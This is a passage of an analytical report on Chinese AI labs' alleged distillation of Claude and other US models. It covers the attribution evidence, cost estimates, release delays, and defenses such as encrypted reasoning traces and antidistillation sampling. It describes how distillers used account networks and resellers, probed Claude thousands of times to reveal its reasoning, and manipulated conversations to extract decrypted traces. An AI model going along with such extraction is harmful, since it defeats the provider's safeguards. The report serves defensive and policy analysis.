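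A lab can also buy other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, an AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from apps and routing services that kept records of their users' exchanges with Claude. It says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, and that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax's purpose was to harvest the exchanges. Reselling popular models could also just be a profitable business, but it would be suspicious for a developer to hide its connection to the service and leave out its own models.

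Buying transcripts is the hardest of these routes to detect. The requests came from ordinary users with ordinary questions, so neither the prompts nor their timing looks unusual. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the practice is therefore hard to stop entirely.

### How Anthropic identified the labs

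Anthropic looks for groups of related accounts and then tries to link them to a company. It identifies related accounts by their synchronized requests, shared payment methods or repeated instructions. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, Anthropic counted nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. People do not use a chatbot at that rate, although a company's automated software might.

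Showing who is behind the accounts is harder. In February Anthropic said it had matched IP addresses, request metadata and other signs of shared infrastructure, and that other companies had seen the same actors on their services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the campaign with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

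A record that leads to a named researcher is strong evidence about who sent the requests. A match with a lab's product plans is weaker evidence, because most labs were working on coding and agent tasks in this period, and any heavy user of Claude might switch quickly to a better version. Anthropic says it is highly confident in each attribution, but it has not published the records.

Shared resellers are the most likely source of error in the count of Alibaba's requests. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a count that assigned whole accounts to Alibaba would include other companies' traffic. According to Exame, Anthropic attributed the activity to a single coordinated effort because the accounts shared one fixed prompt. Counting only the requests that contained that prompt would avoid most of the error.

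Anthropic's claims about what the labs did with the responses are less certain, because it can see the requests and Claude's answers but not the training, which happens on someone else's computers. It nevertheless states that Alibaba used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It may have had unusually good evidence for this, because it says Alibaba also used Claude to build internal systems for developing models, and a programmer who asks Claude to fix such a system has to show it some of the code.

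Outsiders can check only parts of this, and they cannot confirm the counts without Anthropic's logs. The claim about forwarded requests is testable because Moonshot and DeepSeek publish weights. Customers who saved answers from those services during the summer could run the published model on the same prompts and compare the results. A few mismatches would prove little, since the companies might have served a slightly different version from the one they published. But if only the affected customers' answers consistently resembled Claude's, that would be hard to explain otherwise. Anyone could check MiniMax's alleged link to the shell company against corporate records, if Anthropic named it.

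The forwarding claim is another reason to distrust resemblance as evidence of distillation. If some of a Chinese model's apparent answers came directly from Claude, they don't show how the developer trained the model. Only tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

### What the Chinese side says and publishes

The companies that Anthropic and the agencies accuse have mostly said nothing. Alibaba had no comment on the June letter. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not comment on the September report, according to Exame, and none of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's questions. DeepSeek's denial that R1 learned from OpenAI's reasoning is still the most specific reply from any of them, and it predates all of these claims. Companies facing possible sanctions have good reasons to let their lawyers decide what to say, so their silence is not an admission.

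Most of the denials have come from the Chinese government. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. Tom's Hardware reports that China has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the allegations as a pretext to contain it. Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

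The account of those meetings comes from *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times in November 2026. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence does not depend on the American labs, and in much of it researchers describe their own work.

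In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a 72-billion-weight Qwen model. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, refining and scoring the responses, and then training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a small model to organise such work itself. None of the three institutions answered Reuters' questions.

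These documents show that Chinese researchers trained models on American outputs and that some of them worked for one of the accused companies, but they don't prove that the alleged covert campaigns took place. The researchers published what they did, used thousands of examples, whereas Anthropic alleges millions, and mostly trained small models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, so Alibaba's paper may describe a breach, but it doesn't show that the flagship Qwen models depend on GPT.

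The documents also bear on the agencies' suspicion about Beijing. Chinese government papers encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, and a policy package that eight Chinese government bodies published in January 2026 includes guidance supporting it. But Reuters found no instruction to distil American models, which fits the agencies' hedged wording about Beijing's awareness. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that some are unsure whether their own use crosses that line.

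A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each has an obvious interest in the dispute. A former Alibaba engineer said the attraction is that once an American model has answered a difficult question, a Chinese team can reuse the answer in training as often as it likes.

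### American developers that train on others' outputs

Tom's Hardware, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the American developer Thinking Machines also used other companies' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could run the model without false accounts, and this distillation was probably not unauthorised.

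xAI's case is closer to what the Chinese labs stand accused of. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, OpenAI pointed out in August that Elon Musk had admitted, under cross-examination in his lawsuit against the company, to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. OpenAI brought this up while explaining why it was withdrawing its models from the coding tool Cursor, so it had a motive. But an admission in court is better evidence than an accuser's summary of its own logs. It doesn't tell us how much output xAI used, or whether it had any noticeable effect on Grok.

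Distillation may also pass abilities along a chain. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have come originally from Claude, an American competitor. The agencies list Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled. If Grok had learned from GPT, DeepSeek would also have learned a little from OpenAI's model through its requests to xAI. None of these developers could easily tell which company's work it was using.

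### What a count of exchanges measures

An exchange is one request and one response, and the amount of useful content in it varies widely, so the table does not rank the labs by how much they gained. A chatbot may answer a question in one exchange, while a model repairing a program may need a separate request for every file it opens and every test it runs. If a typical coding task takes 50 requests, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would cover fewer than half a million tasks.

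Many of the exchanges also had purposes other than training a student model. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says the company used most of them to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Cleaning can improve the data, but it adds few new examples. Labs also used Claude as an ordinary programming assistant. The agencies say MiniMax wrote internal software with Claude Code, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to work on model architecture and on practice environments for reinforcement learning. This speeds up a lab's research, but it isn't distillation, and any customer in a permitted country can use Claude the same way.

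Anthropic says one lab tried more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful ones at a larger scale. The total count includes both the failures and the responses that were worth training on.

The experiments with smaller models suggest that even useful responses have sharply diminishing returns. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about a thousand times the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, but the benefit is unlikely to be even ten times as large. DeepSeek's smaller collection concentrated on reasoning and grading, and it could have helped a good deal if the requests were well chosen.

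The counts could also understate what a lab gained. They omit transcripts that SenseTime bought or MiniMax collected through its reseller. A few thousand exchanges in which Claude explains how to grade an answer add little to a total in the millions, but they can shape the reward for a whole reinforcement learning run.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can substantially improve a model's agent skills, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This would be the most relevant evidence available if the student model was close to Qwen or Kimi in size and ability. But Anthropic has not given the student's size, its scores before and after distillation, or the number of exchanges it trained on.

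## How far distillation replaces compute and secret methods

In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies that distil American models on an industrial scale develop their own models much faster and spend less on training them. The advisory's summary gives no figure for either saving. A developer has to pay for pretraining, reinforcement learning, failed experiments, training data and the researchers who come up with the ideas, and a rival's answers reduce some of these costs far more than others.

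### What the $5.6 million covers

The usual evidence that a frontier model can be cheap is the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives $5.576 million. The chip-hours, equal to about 57 days' use of the whole cluster, cover pretraining, post-training, and a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts. DeepSeek wrote in its own report that they exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one part of a design to see what it contributes.

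The figure is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of one successful training run but not of developing V3, which is why The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, called it misleading. The American agencies' narrower complaint is that it leaves out distilled data, which is probably one of the smaller omissions.

The larger cost figures are uncertain. TweakTown's *DeepSeek misled the AI market* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek's chips and training cost $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the widely quoted figure for V3. That is much too high as the cost of V3 alone, because DeepSeek could use the same 30,000 chips for many models. American figures are also imprecise. TweakTown puts the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million to $200 million. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's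 chief executive, said in 2023 that training the company's foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but gave no breakdown.

### The price of 16 million exchanges

Anthropic's February accusation covered 16 million exchanges, and the bill for them depends mainly on their length. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 160 to 400 billion tokens in total. Anthropic has not said what the labs paid, so the table assumes a list price of $25 per million tokens and also shows the bill at $50, the price Exame gives for Fable output. The 2,000-token row represents a short answer with little working.

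| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Bill at $25 per million | Bill at $50 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | $4 million | $8 million |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | $10 million | $20 million |

The lower rows probably overstate the cost. Providers usually charge much less for input tokens than for output tokens, and a coding agent sends a lot of input because it has to show the model its files and test results. If four-fifths of a 25,000-token exchange were input at an assumed $5 per million tokens, the $10 million would fall to $3.6 million. Shared subscriptions and resellers with stolen keys would reduce it further.

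The campaign would therefore have cost about as much as V3's final training run, within a factor of two or three, but far less than leading labs spend on research. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024. Even a $10 million campaign would cost only about 0.06% of that.

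The same assumptions help to judge the agencies' complaint about V3. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost between $37,500 and $94,000 at the lower price. If DeepSeek had bought a similar amount of text while it was building V3, the bill would have added less than 2% to the $5.6 million. The campaigns that Anthropic described in September involved 190 million exchanges, which would cost between $48 million and $119 million at the same price. A Chinese start-up would certainly notice that expense, so cheap resellers matter much more at that scale.

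Lambert explains in Interconnects why a lab might still consider this good value. Chinese labs often have more money than chips to spend it on, and an API lets them buy the results of computation they can't do themselves. Getting around a ban on an API is also easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips and setting them up. API customers pay as they go, whereas a research cluster requires a huge commitment in advance. Creating such data independently takes a lot of compute. To do so for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, the team used millions of chip-hours, partly on a US supercomputer, and some cloud credits.

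### Which costs a teacher's answers replace

Distillation most directly replaces spending on training data. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that Western labs pay data companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have experts in maths, medicine or finance solve tasks and write down their reasoning. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, calls this distilling from humans. Chinese labs distil from models instead because it is vastly cheaper, gives much of the same quality and avoids the trouble of managing people. Zyphra also distils from models.

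If that is right, a lab that lost access to its teacher model could still get the data, but would pay more for it. Beren points out that China has plenty of experts who could write the data, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a Chinese data industry will appear if labs need one. Neither estimates how long this would take or what it would cost.

Even the low estimate for the February campaigns, 160 billion tokens, would be a substantial supply of post-training data, although a careful distiller would throw much of it away. By comparison, Epoch AI calculates that the examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 came to around 4 billion tokens. Olmo 3's data for supervised fine-tuning came to 20 billion, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert writes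 that finding the prompts is often harder than getting the answers, especially prompts that come with an environment for later reinforcement learning.

A teacher's answers can make up for some pretraining but cannot replace it. Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match the Qwen2.5 models of various sizes that DeepSeek distilled from R1. An ordinary model seemed to need several times as much compute as the distilled models on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and more than a hundred times as much on MATH. Epoch AI finds the difference between the two tests suspicious, and the distilled models' scores suggest a reason for it.

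| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Shrinking R1's student from 32 billion to 7 billion weights lowered its score by 1.5 points on MATH and 13 on GPQA. GPQA requires a lot of scientific knowledge, which a model mostly picks up in pretraining, while MATH requires working carefully through a problem, which traces teach well. A lab that reports only its maths score can therefore make distillation wrongly look like a substitute for pretraining.

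A developer that wants a strong student still has to pretrain a strong base or download someone else's. Thinking Machines used Kimi's answers to start Inkling's fine-tuning but did the pretraining itself, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Beren says that teacher data helps most when developers add it early, in pretraining or in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more specialised material. This adds good text to the training run, but the developer still needs the run.

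Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that is hardest to replace with a rival's answers, because it needs a constant supply of the model's own attempts. Lambert says that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model can't generate them. Beren says that training on another model's responses at this stage does harm.

Distillation can make reinforcement learning start faster, though. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 tries. If it makes 16 attempts, as R1-Zero did, there is only a 15% chance that any of them is right, and if none is, the model learns nothing from that problem. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in five, the chance of at least one correct attempt rises to 97%. A lab without a teacher can instead have the model make many attempts, fine-tune it on the correct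 ones and repeat. Beren considers this perfectly workable but somewhat wasteful of compute, and R1-Zero shows that a strong base model may not need this fine-tuning at all.

In Beren's experience, the difficult part is building a wide variety of practice environments that the model can't cheat, software that checks its work without making too many mistakes, and systems that keep thousands of chips working together. A lab has to do this itself. That is mostly persuasive, but Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to work on practice environments, and a strong coding assistant could speed up all this engineering. Lambert is more sceptical about using a rival as a grader during training. He says Fable would be too expensive, graders are messy, and the labs used too few samples for it to have had much effect. His last point fits the 150,000 exchanges of February better than the 12 million that Anthropic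 later attributed to DeepSeek over 14 days.

When R1 came out, distillation could not save much money on reasoning training. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's final run. TechSpot reports that the training took 80 hours on 512 H800 chips, which would cost about $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so the total presumably includes other work, such as training R1-Zero. Labs have since scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important, because supervised fine-tuning, where it helps most, now accounts for a smaller share of the final performance.

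Followers still have to work through almost all of their failed experiments themselves. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They might have used even more without a teacher, but distillation hasn't removed their need for research. Distillation also requires its own experiments, because a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Lambert says that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open project that publishes reasoning data, have had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model.

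### What outputs give away and what stays secret

The answers a customer gets from a model don't contain its weights or show how the developer arranged the network, which data it used and in what proportions, how it designed its rewards, or which ideas it tried and abandoned. Outsiders can pick up hints, but these fall far short of the full method. Epoch AI guesses from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Some researchers guess whose text a model trained on from the words it uses unusually often.

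Reasoning traces come closest to revealing a developer's secret methods. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* says that traces can contain information that the final answer leaves out. But a trace shows how the model solves a problem, while the trade secret is how the developer trained it to solve problems that way. Even from a million geometry solutions, a rival would not learn how the developer checked answers during training or stopped the model from cheating.

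A distiller trains its own model to give answers similar to a rival's, but it never learns how the rival built its model. Wildeford and Bearman compare the distiller to a restaurant owner who orders a rival's famous dish hundreds of times until he has worked out the recipe, which is slightly wrong because the distiller only learns to imitate the dish. Its model may be no help at all when the rival releases a new one.

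Recovering a method is quite different from distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team knew only the broad outline of the design when it built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The team had to invent the missing details, and it could apply what it learned to the next problem, which a distiller generally can't.

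Distillation therefore lowers the value of some secrets without revealing them. If a lab's secret method makes its model better at fixing software, anyone who buys enough of the model's fixes can get part of the benefit by training on them. If the secret is a way to train the same model with half the chips, selling answers doesn't give it away, because the answers look the same however many chips were used in training. Compute-poor labs most need efficiency, which distillation can't supply.

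Labs can also learn from a rival's success without distilling its model. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI suggests a "four-minute mile" effect, in which one success persuades others that the goal is worth the effort. No defense against distillation would prevent this, because the useful information was that o1 existed.

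### How much of a compute gap distillation can close

Epoch AI, which offers the most careful estimate, guesses that a lab can reach roughly the same broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size while using six times fewer tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Another is that people who compared GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. That figure overstates the smaller model's ability, because it does worse on other tests, particularly those that need a lot of remembered knowledge.

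A several-fold saving in compute is not enough for MiniMax and Zhipu to close the gap with Anthropic, which spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two labs combined. The gap between the United States and China is narrower. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of a little over five. If Chinese labs could cut their compute needs to a third across the board, the effective ratio would be less than two.

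Distillation saves compute on only part of a lab's work. If that part uses a quarter of the lab's compute, a threefold saving on it reduces the total by only 17%, because the experiments and the reinforcement learning still need as much compute as before. The quarter is an invented figure. Nobody has published the real one, and much of the disagreement about distillation is over how large it is.

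Wildeford and Bearman make the best case that distillation matters a lot. They argue that distillers skip the research investment behind a frontier model and can then give away the result, while American companies have to recover billions of dollars through subscriptions and API fees. They also think the gains compound. A lab that distills a better coding agent can use it to write training data, build infrastructure and run evaluations, so even a modest gain helps with its next model. This argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't require distillation to replace most of the work. They admit, though, that the size of the transfer is unclear and that reasonable people disagree about it. Bearman works at IAPS, which recommends measures against distillation, but both were writing in a personal capacity.

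*Minding the Gap*, a report by the Washington policy group SCSP, describes a shrinking American lead. Its online version, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, uses Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. The gap grew to 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. SCSP also argues that access to a teacher model builds lasting capacity, because the student model keeps what it learned after the teacher's owner closes the accounts.

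SCSP itself warns that convergence doesn't prove that distillation caused it, and the timing doesn't fit neatly either. The gap was smallest before nearly all the campaigns for which Anthropic has published counts, and it tripled during a year in which, according to the agencies, distillation continued. Distillation may still have helped Chinese labs, since American labs were spending much more on compute by then and the gap might have grown further without distillation.

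The case against distillation as a substitute for compute and secret methods rests on how labs train models. Lambert describes a set of distilled examples as the start of "a long, strenuous process" of generating more data, filtering it and polishing the model with extensive reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where it is far behind, such as the physics problems in the CritPt benchmark. Beren believes that a complete cut-off would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. Both have inside knowledge of this work, which gives their view some weight, but neither is neutral, because Beren's company, Zyphra, distils from other companies' models and Lambert builds open ones.

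A follower also can't copy a model that nobody sells yet. Even if it starts collecting answers on the day of release, it still has to train its own model. Epoch AI points out that a three-month training run, for example, gives the leaders three months to move on. They can lengthen the delay by keeping their strongest models to themselves or offering them only to chosen customers. Timing also matters in the case of Kimi K3. In July, two months before the agencies made the same claim, Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop it. Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have had any real effect on K3. He is reasoning from release dates and has no access to anyone's logs, but the government has not published its evidence.

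A student model can outperform its teacher if the developer adds training of its own. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside Anthropic. According to Alberto, in *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, K3 beat Fable on a few benchmarks, and many people took this as proof that Moonshot hadn't distilled Fable, because they assumed a student can't outdo its teacher. K3's results are good evidence that Moonshot did a lot of its own work, but they don't show whether it had a head start from distilling Fable.

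Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. According to Just Security, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips. If these claims are true, the labs were seeking chips while they were collecting answers, which suggests that distillation had not replaced compute for them. The two may make each other more useful, because a lab with more chips can do more with a good set of answers. Distillation probably weakens chip controls, as Anthropic and Just Security argue, but the labs' efforts to get chips suggest that the controls still hurt.

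### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Autumn 2026 provided a rough test, because distillation and access to chips overseas both became harder at about the same time. On 12 October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected from Claude by about 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In November the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres.

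A week after that rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two of the accused labs. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so. One source said the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The source also said Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the chip restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

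Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, with K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. *路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型* (2026), an article on the Reuters report by the Hong Kong news service etnet, adds that Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign suppliers. A person familiar with its operations said that China's available compute couldn't fill the gap and thought K4 might slip to around mid-2027. Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

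All of these sources are anonymous, and insiders at a lab that has fallen behind may prefer to blame Washington or Anthropic instead of their own engineering. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation, according to VOA.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would affect certain Chinese labs sooner, because they interfere with post-training for the releases between flagship models. He said limits on remote compute would have a major impact on the large pretraining runs that flagships need. This matches the breakdown of costs, since a teacher model's answers are used mostly in post-training and do little for pretraining.

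The events at Z.ai don't quite fit Chan's account, though. Reuters' source linked the safeguards to the flagship release, GLM-5.5. Three days before the report, Z.ai had released GLM-5.4, an intermediate model built on an existing base of 750 billion weights, which is the kind of release Chan would expect the safeguards to delay. GLM-5.4 may still have come later or turned out weaker than Z.ai wanted, and GLM-5.5 will need post-training too. But a model four times the size of the last one can be late for many reasons, and the report doesn't show how many weeks of delay the safeguards caused.

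The missed November date is somewhat better evidence about distillation than the forecasts for 2027. The compute rule took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished, so it can hardly have caused the original delay unless data centres turned Z.ai away in advance. From then on the causes overlap, because a lab with fewer chips can generate less of its own data and so relies more on a teacher model, while losing access to a teacher increases its need for chips.

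The sources quantified only the effect of losing compute on Moonshot. The company forecast that a complete cut-off would double the time between its releases. That is a large effect, but the cut-off had not happened, and Moonshot was leasing more compute in Europe to avoid it. The sources said only that safeguards against distillation had slowed development. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while Zhipu (Z.ai) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese hardware. The chip rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more than Z.ai, whether or not Moonshot can keep training on rivals' answers.

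That supply had not run out, either. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had started distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. Earlier in the autumn, The Information had reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defenses. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that this report also rests on anonymous sources and that no one has published technical records to confirm it. If both reports are right, the labs switched to other companies' models when some became harder to distill, which is a smaller loss than having none to distill.

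Interconnected expects that permanently losing the ability to distill frontier models would set labs back only temporarily, and would hurt independent labs most. Large technology companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos or Xiaomi's device usage records. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot fit that prediction, since both are independent, but Reuters reported on only those two labs, and a delay at Alibaba or ByteDance could easily have gone unnoticed.

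## Hiding or altering what the model shows

A provider can't stop paying customers from saving a model's answers, but it controls how much text they receive and in what form. The most common anti-distillation measure is to hide the reasoning trace. A more experimental one is to alter the text so that a person can still use it but a student model learns less from it. Both make the product worse for some honest customers, so a provider has to weigh that harm against the protection it gains.

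### From visible traces to encrypted ones

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and showed customers a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI wanted to check o1's traces for signs of trouble, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and thought they would be informative only if it did not train the model to make them presentable. It also didn't want customers to read reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies, so it hid the traces. OpenAI admitted that the decision had disadvantages, and said it had tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answers.

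Other developers were more open at first. DeepSeek showed R1's full traces, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking showed its own, from which the s1 team collected its 1,000 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, also returned its full reasoning. Google switched to summaries in May 2025. Anthropic did so with its Claude 4 models, which return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full trace, according to AWS's customer guide *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Extended thinking* that summaries keep the full benefits of the model's reasoning "while preventing misuse".

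Anthropic has since cut back further on what it shows. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer guide, models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 return a summary by default, while Opus 4.7 and later models return an empty field unless the customer asks for the summary. A separate model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw trace. Several of the newest models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI and Google also limit what they show, as Allouah and colleagues note, so none of the three companies routinely sells access to a raw trace.

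Developers of open-weight models can't hide traces in the same way, because anyone who runs such a model on their own computer can see every token it produces. This includes OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, although OpenAI hides the reasoning of the models it sells. Researchers who test anti-distillation measures use open models as teachers because they need to see the traces and control how the model generates them.

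A model keeps no memory between requests, so the customer's software sends the whole conversation back each time. A coding agent that pauses while the software runs a test needs its earlier reasoning when the result arrives, but if the trace is hidden, the software has no readable text to send back. Anthropic solves this with the encrypted copy, which the software stores without being able to read and returns with the next request. Anthropic's servers then decrypt it for the model. OpenAI and Google use similar encrypted copies.

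Distillers found that they could get around encryption by manipulating a conversation so that Claude, which can read the decrypted trace, revealed it. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes the company's response. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages in a request are the same as when Claude produced the encrypted trace. If they have changed, the API rejects the request or, if the customer prefers, answers without the trace. On four of the newest models, an encrypted trace also works only for the account that created it and accounts linked to it, which makes it harder for distillers to continue a conversation from a new account after a ban.

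This check is inconvenient for honest developers, whose software edits old messages all the time. Anthropic's developer guide, also titled *Preserved thinking*, lists common habits that now cause errors, such as updating the current time in the model's instructions, adding a tool halfway through a session, or deleting an old reminder. Anthropic offers a replacement for most of them, and says that leaving old messages alone also makes requests cheaper because it can reuse earlier work on them. Still, it wrote in September that models after Fable 5.1 would enforce the check for all users, and then exempted older accounts on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 apply it to everyone. The 90% to 99% fall in collected data that Anthropic announced in October covers all its new safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much this check contributes.

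Some providers used to return the probabilities of individual tokens, which are more useful to a distiller than the tokens alone. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), many have restricted access to these probabilities, partly because researchers showed in 2024 that they could extract part of a commercial model's internals through its API.

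### Making the text harder to learn from

Altering the text is meant to protect a provider that still wants to show its customers some reasoning. In 2025 Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which interferes with the teacher's choice of each token. Allouah and colleagues express the idea with a general rule, simplified here to a single token:

$$p'(a) \propto p(a)\, e^{-\lambda v(a)}$$

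Here $p(a)$ is the teacher's ordinary probability for token $a$, $v(a)$ is an estimate of how much a student would gain by training on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defense. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and at higher values sampling shifts from the most instructive tokens towards others that are still reasonably likely under $p$. The provider doesn't know what student a distiller will train, so it estimates $v(a)$ with a small proxy student. Antidistillation sampling does this by estimating how training on each possible token would change the proxy's performance on a task, which is slow.

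Allouah and colleagues designed a cheaper version called Product of Experts. It measures a token's value by the gap between the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities, on the theory that the student has most to learn where the teacher is much more confident than the proxy. With $s(a)$ for the proxy's probability and $\gamma$ for the strength, the rule becomes a weighted blend of the two models:

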